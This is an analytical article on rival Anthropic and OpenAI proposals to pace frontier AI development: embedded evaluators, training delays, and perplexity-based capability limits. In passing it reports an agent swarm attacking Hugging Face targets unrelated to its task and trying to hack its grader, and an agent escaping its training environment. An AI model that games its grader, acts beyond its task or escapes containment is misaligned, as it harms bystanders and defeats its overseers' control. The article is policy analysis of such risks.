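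Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is more interested in who should decide the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he notes that Amodei proposed slowing down while Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to list its shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown can benefit the leading company because it may preserve its lead.

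Karpf's question also applies to Altman, who had welcomed the proposal and said that month that the industry could police AI safety. OpenAI had less of a lead to protect by then, but a slowdown could give it time to catch up. Companies in almost any position in the race have a commercial reason to want some kind of pause, so a motive alone isn't enough to show that a proposal is bad. But these motives are a good reason to have someone other than the companies write the rules and check that everyone follows them.

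Warnings about AI can also be good for business, because they imply that a product is powerful and can make the person giving them look responsible to deal with. But a critic quoted by Fortune alongside Sacks blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which has fed opposition to new data centers around the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both need those data centers, so even if the warnings are only marketing, they also hurt business.

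### What Altman and the critics claimed to know

Altman's remark seems to have drawn very little commentary. People who wanted to argue about Anthropic that day had a much blunter statement to discuss.

Altman, who leads Anthropic's closest competitor, claimed not to know whether Anthropic was safe. The signatories claimed to know that it wasn't, and most of them don't compete with it. One exception is Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Several other signatories run or invest in technology businesses that Anthropic's success or its preferred rules could hurt, and Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI when it launched in 2023. But a signatory who is a mathematician or a novelist has no obvious commercial reason to hurt Anthropic's share offering.

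The signatories could be so confident partly because they were judging different things from Altman. He was asked about safety practices, many of which a rival can't see. They relied on Anthropic's warnings, plans, policy changes and lobbying, which anyone could read about. This evidence can show that a company is taking a risk it admits is enormous, but not how well it is managing that risk from day to day.

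Someone who thinks that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely can conclude that Anthropic is unsafe without inside information. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, but the statement names only Anthropic. Its organizers justify this by saying that Anthropic, unusually, uses safety as a selling point. That is a good reason to hold the company to its claims, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals.

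Coxon was in a better position to judge than Altman or most of the signatories, because he had seen both companies from the inside. His criticism of Anthropic was close to theirs, but he also applied it to OpenAI.

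## Anthropic's response and both companies' proposals to slow down

Anthropic answered several of its critics that autumn, but neither Amodei nor a spokesperson seems to have replied publicly to Altman's remark at DealBook.

Anthropic didn't need to reply, since Altman hadn't accused it of anything. A reply would also have kept a headline linking doubts about Anthropic's safety to its share offering in the news for a second day. The obvious honest answer was that Anthropic couldn't vouch for OpenAI either, and saying so would have confirmed half of what Altman said.

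### What a company may say around an IPO

US securities law gave Anthropic another reason to be careful that week, though no source reports that this is why it kept quiet. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the general public until it has filed a registration statement. Between filing and SEC clearance, the company may talk to investors, but any written or broadcast promotion of the shares generally must follow the rules for a prospectus.

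Publicity that stirs up interest in a company can count as an "offer" even if nobody mentions the shares. If a company breaks the rule, which is known as gun-jumping, the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

The law lets a company keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives its customers. A reply to a rival about safety, hours before the company prices its IPO, is harder to classify because customers and investors both care about safety. Google had a similar problem in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with its founders days before its IPO. Google went ahead with the offering but added the whole interview to its prospectus.

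A flat "yes, we are safe" would also have been hard to reconcile with more than 90 pages of risk factors, and investors could have sued if it proved misleading.

Companies usually stay careful for a few weeks after trading starts. Dealers in newly listed shares must make a prospectus available for 25 days, a period that ran until about mid-December for Anthropic.

But Amodei talked about safety a good deal in those months. He published an essay on slowing down in September, after Anthropic had submitted its draft S-1, and defended the company's record on X five days before the S-1 became public. Two more long statements followed within two weeks of the listing. The law clearly didn't stop him from discussing AI safety in general, though his lawyers may have been stricter about 18 November itself.

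### Amodei on free will and rival chief executives

The first of those statements came on 25 November, in reply to an Axios story. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were pushing back against a view its sources called common inside Anthropic. The view was that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

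Amodei wrote on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same phrase Altman had used at DealBook about handing over control. But he was more open to letting AI finish particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software.

He also accepted that companies might need to restrict how independently AI builds the next AI systems, and to slow or stop some uses so that people could adapt to losing jobs.

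Amodei and Altman hardly differed on the principle. Amodei nevertheless accused "some AI CEOs" of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his complaint that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

The published quotations don't name Altman. He had talked at length about human control a week earlier, so he fits the description, but other executives who were pushing back fit it too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans, although he too could have taken offense.

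If Amodei did mean Altman, the complaint was awkward for Anthropic as well. A company that took "AI should be just a tool" literally would be unlikely to sell agents like OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

### The September essay

Amodei asked for a slowdown two months before Altman asked for more caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed.

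One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei described a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its members for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work.

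The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He didn't say how likely this was. He also didn't consider the attack OpenAI's problem alone, since Anthropic's own models had been involved in similar, milder incidents. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to them.

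People had called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thought it made little sense then. Those models couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

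His plan had three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.
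2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law is hostile to rivals who agree to hold back a product.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

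Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

#### Support from Altman and Musk

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably, according to Karpf. Altman's support is more striking because Amodei had based one of his two main arguments on an accident at OpenAI. Altman also told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

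At that stage, a company could endorse the essay without slowing anything down. Altman's October remarks about accepting some harm from AI also left it unclear how much delay he would accept. Revell took those remarks as resistance to Anthropic's call.

The first step progressed furthest. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November. Amodei wrote in his second essay that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. On the third step, he praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help in an emergency, but it is much less than an agreement on pace.

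### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. In it, he revealed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and the delay made the news (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data before the company refines its behavior.

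*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation for the pause. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted to use the pause mainly to protect the model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks a long time in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

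If the original start date was in the first half of November, Anthropic was already delaying its next training run when Altman said he didn't know whether it was developing AI safely. The delay was highly relevant to that question, but nothing suggests he knew about it.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more powerful.

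The 14-day wait complements the pause in releases by also briefly keeping a new model out of Anthropic's own capabilities research. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was making a further sacrifice, not mentioned in the headlines, by moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

#### How much time the measures buy

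The proposals would slow AI development less than they appear to, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

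A six-week pause in pretraining can amount to a delay of only three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff and AI systems can keep improving their methods during the pause, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If a developer kept using it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait directly slows the loop in which each AI model helps build the next, and it applies again with every new AI model.

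These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and the model behind them assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Someone who expects slower progress needn't accept the exact numbers. The ranking of the two measures seems more reliable, because it follows from what each one interrupts.

Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment. If the weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, the delay could be worthwhile even if the dangerous model arrives at almost the same time. Outsiders can't yet tell whether security has improved, and Anthropic didn't publish a standard it has to meet before training starts.

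#### The law Amodei wants

The voluntary measures were meant as a first step toward a law. Amodei proposed five elements for federal legislation, and Lifland quotes most of them in detail.

Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block any training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

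The fourth element is a speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants this to rule out the extreme case, in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. He doesn't want to ban every use of AI in AI research, since companies have used it for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently.

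Lifland's group estimates that such a rule would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. It calls those estimates generous because they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule that covered only "significantly" more capable models would encourage companies to advance in small steps.

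The fifth element, pacing itself, would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is easier to verify because inspectors can count chips, whereas people will keep arguing over whether a safeguard is good enough.

Amodei also wrote that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, but he objects to Amodei's premise that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". He complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A few extra months are valuable if alignment is mostly a matter of doing careful work, but they may not be if it needs a breakthrough.

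Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so his group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

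### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Part 2. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

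Under the proposal's two principles, developers would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would also have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

The second principle is close to the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, extended to the whole industry. It is also close to Amodei's fifth element.

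OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. As evidence, it cited its own decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

#### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies would need a shared measure to agree on a limit, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea a week earlier. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores.

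Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time, and before each piece it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a passage has four pieces, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely continuations each time. Better models score lower, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

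This has advantages as the basis for an agreement. It is a single number that takes little compute to calculate, and it tends to improve steadily as developers train larger models on more data, so a company could often predict when it would reach a threshold.

It also has serious problems. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and adjusts for how each model divides it into pieces, and a model that saw the text during training will get a misleadingly good score. Perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. A developer can make a model much better at hacking or research by training it with rewards, giving it tools or running thousands of copies together, and its perplexity may barely change or get worse. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was dangerous partly because so many agents worked together, which a text-prediction score doesn't measure.

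The number is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people. For years, language models that nobody would call superintelligent have predicted the next word better than humans do. A limit on intelligence "relative to people" would need some way of converting the number into a comparison with human intelligence.

Perhaps for that reason, Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, not just on a score. That is sensible, but it requires a judgment about oversight, and two companies could look at identical perplexity scores and disagree.

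Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because a limit that moves only when somebody has demonstrated adequate safeguards could still delay a company for a long time. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, so for now the proposal can't delay anyone.

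### How the two proposals compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Anthropic, through voluntary steps; then the government, by law | All frontier developers, by agreement |
| Yardstick | Risk assessments, capability thresholds and a waiting period in days | Perplexity, with the first threshold tied to whether people can monitor models |
| Who checks | Embedded evaluators, agencies and licensed testers | Not specified |
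| If a rival refuses | Under the proposed law, the government could block its models | Not specified |

Anthropic's written proposal is much more developed than OpenAI's, partly because Amodei outlined legislation while Altman and Brockman called their text a starting point for shared standards. But OpenAI has done more than it proposed. It already had embedded assessors and says it had already paused once.

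The two companies disagree most about going first. Amodei wants Anthropic to demonstrate each measure before the law requires it, which is his "race to the top" argument again. OpenAI stresses what a company loses by being cautious alone. OpenAI is right that in the prisoner's dilemma slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic has kept its own measures small enough to withstand that disadvantage. Either company would go further than a six-week delay and a 14-day trial if it were sure that its rivals would do the same.

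Neither proposal deals well with a rival that refuses to slow down. Amodei's answer depends on a law that Congress hasn't passed. Until it does, Anthropic can end its experiment whenever it likes, and its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't commit it to wait for a careless competitor in a close race. Altman and Brockman propose no penalty, so every company would still be tempted to break the agreement.

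Foreign developers are a harder case because an American agency can't block a model in China. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while taking reasonable precautions at home. He supports three bills on chip exports and chip security, and thinks the American lead is big enough to allow for some delay. But he also says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese companies not at all.

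### Whether either plan would lift the fog

The two proposals would reveal different things to a rival.

If companies shared perplexity scores, each would mainly learn how capable its rivals' models are. OpenAI has begun by publishing its own scores. In the models of AI races described earlier, though, this knowledge can backfire, because two companies that discover they are almost level may both cut corners. Without a binding limit, companies could also start competing for the best score. Sharing scores would be safer under such a limit, because a company that learned it was slightly behind couldn't simply rush past the threshold.

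OpenAI's second principle would be more useful here. If developers had to demonstrate their safeguards to an independent party, competitors could learn that a rival had met the standard without learning how it built its models. How well this works would depend on who that party is, which Altman and Brockman do not specify.

Embedded evaluators come closer to what Altman said was missing. They can see whether a company follows its own rules, how it trains its unreleased models, and whether a promised delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that its next model isn't already in training, or that its researchers leave a new model alone for 14 days. OpenAI's pause in September is just as hard to confirm from outside. Evaluators could confirm both companies' delays if their contracts let them publish what they find.

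These two pauses also show how companies lose out when they can't check on each other. OpenAI stopped by itself in September and complained of losing ground. Anthropic put off its own training run in November, and Amodei called the sacrifice very substantial. If they had paused together and been able to check on each other, neither would have lost ground to the other, although both might have lost some to Google or to Chinese developers.

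Arranging that would not require a treaty. OpenAI has chosen METR as one of its embedded assessors, and Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. An organization with staff inside both companies could tell each whether the other had stopped, and for how long, without sharing either company's technical secrets. Competition law might still be an obstacle if the companies agreed in advance to stop together, which is why Amodei's second step needs the government's help.
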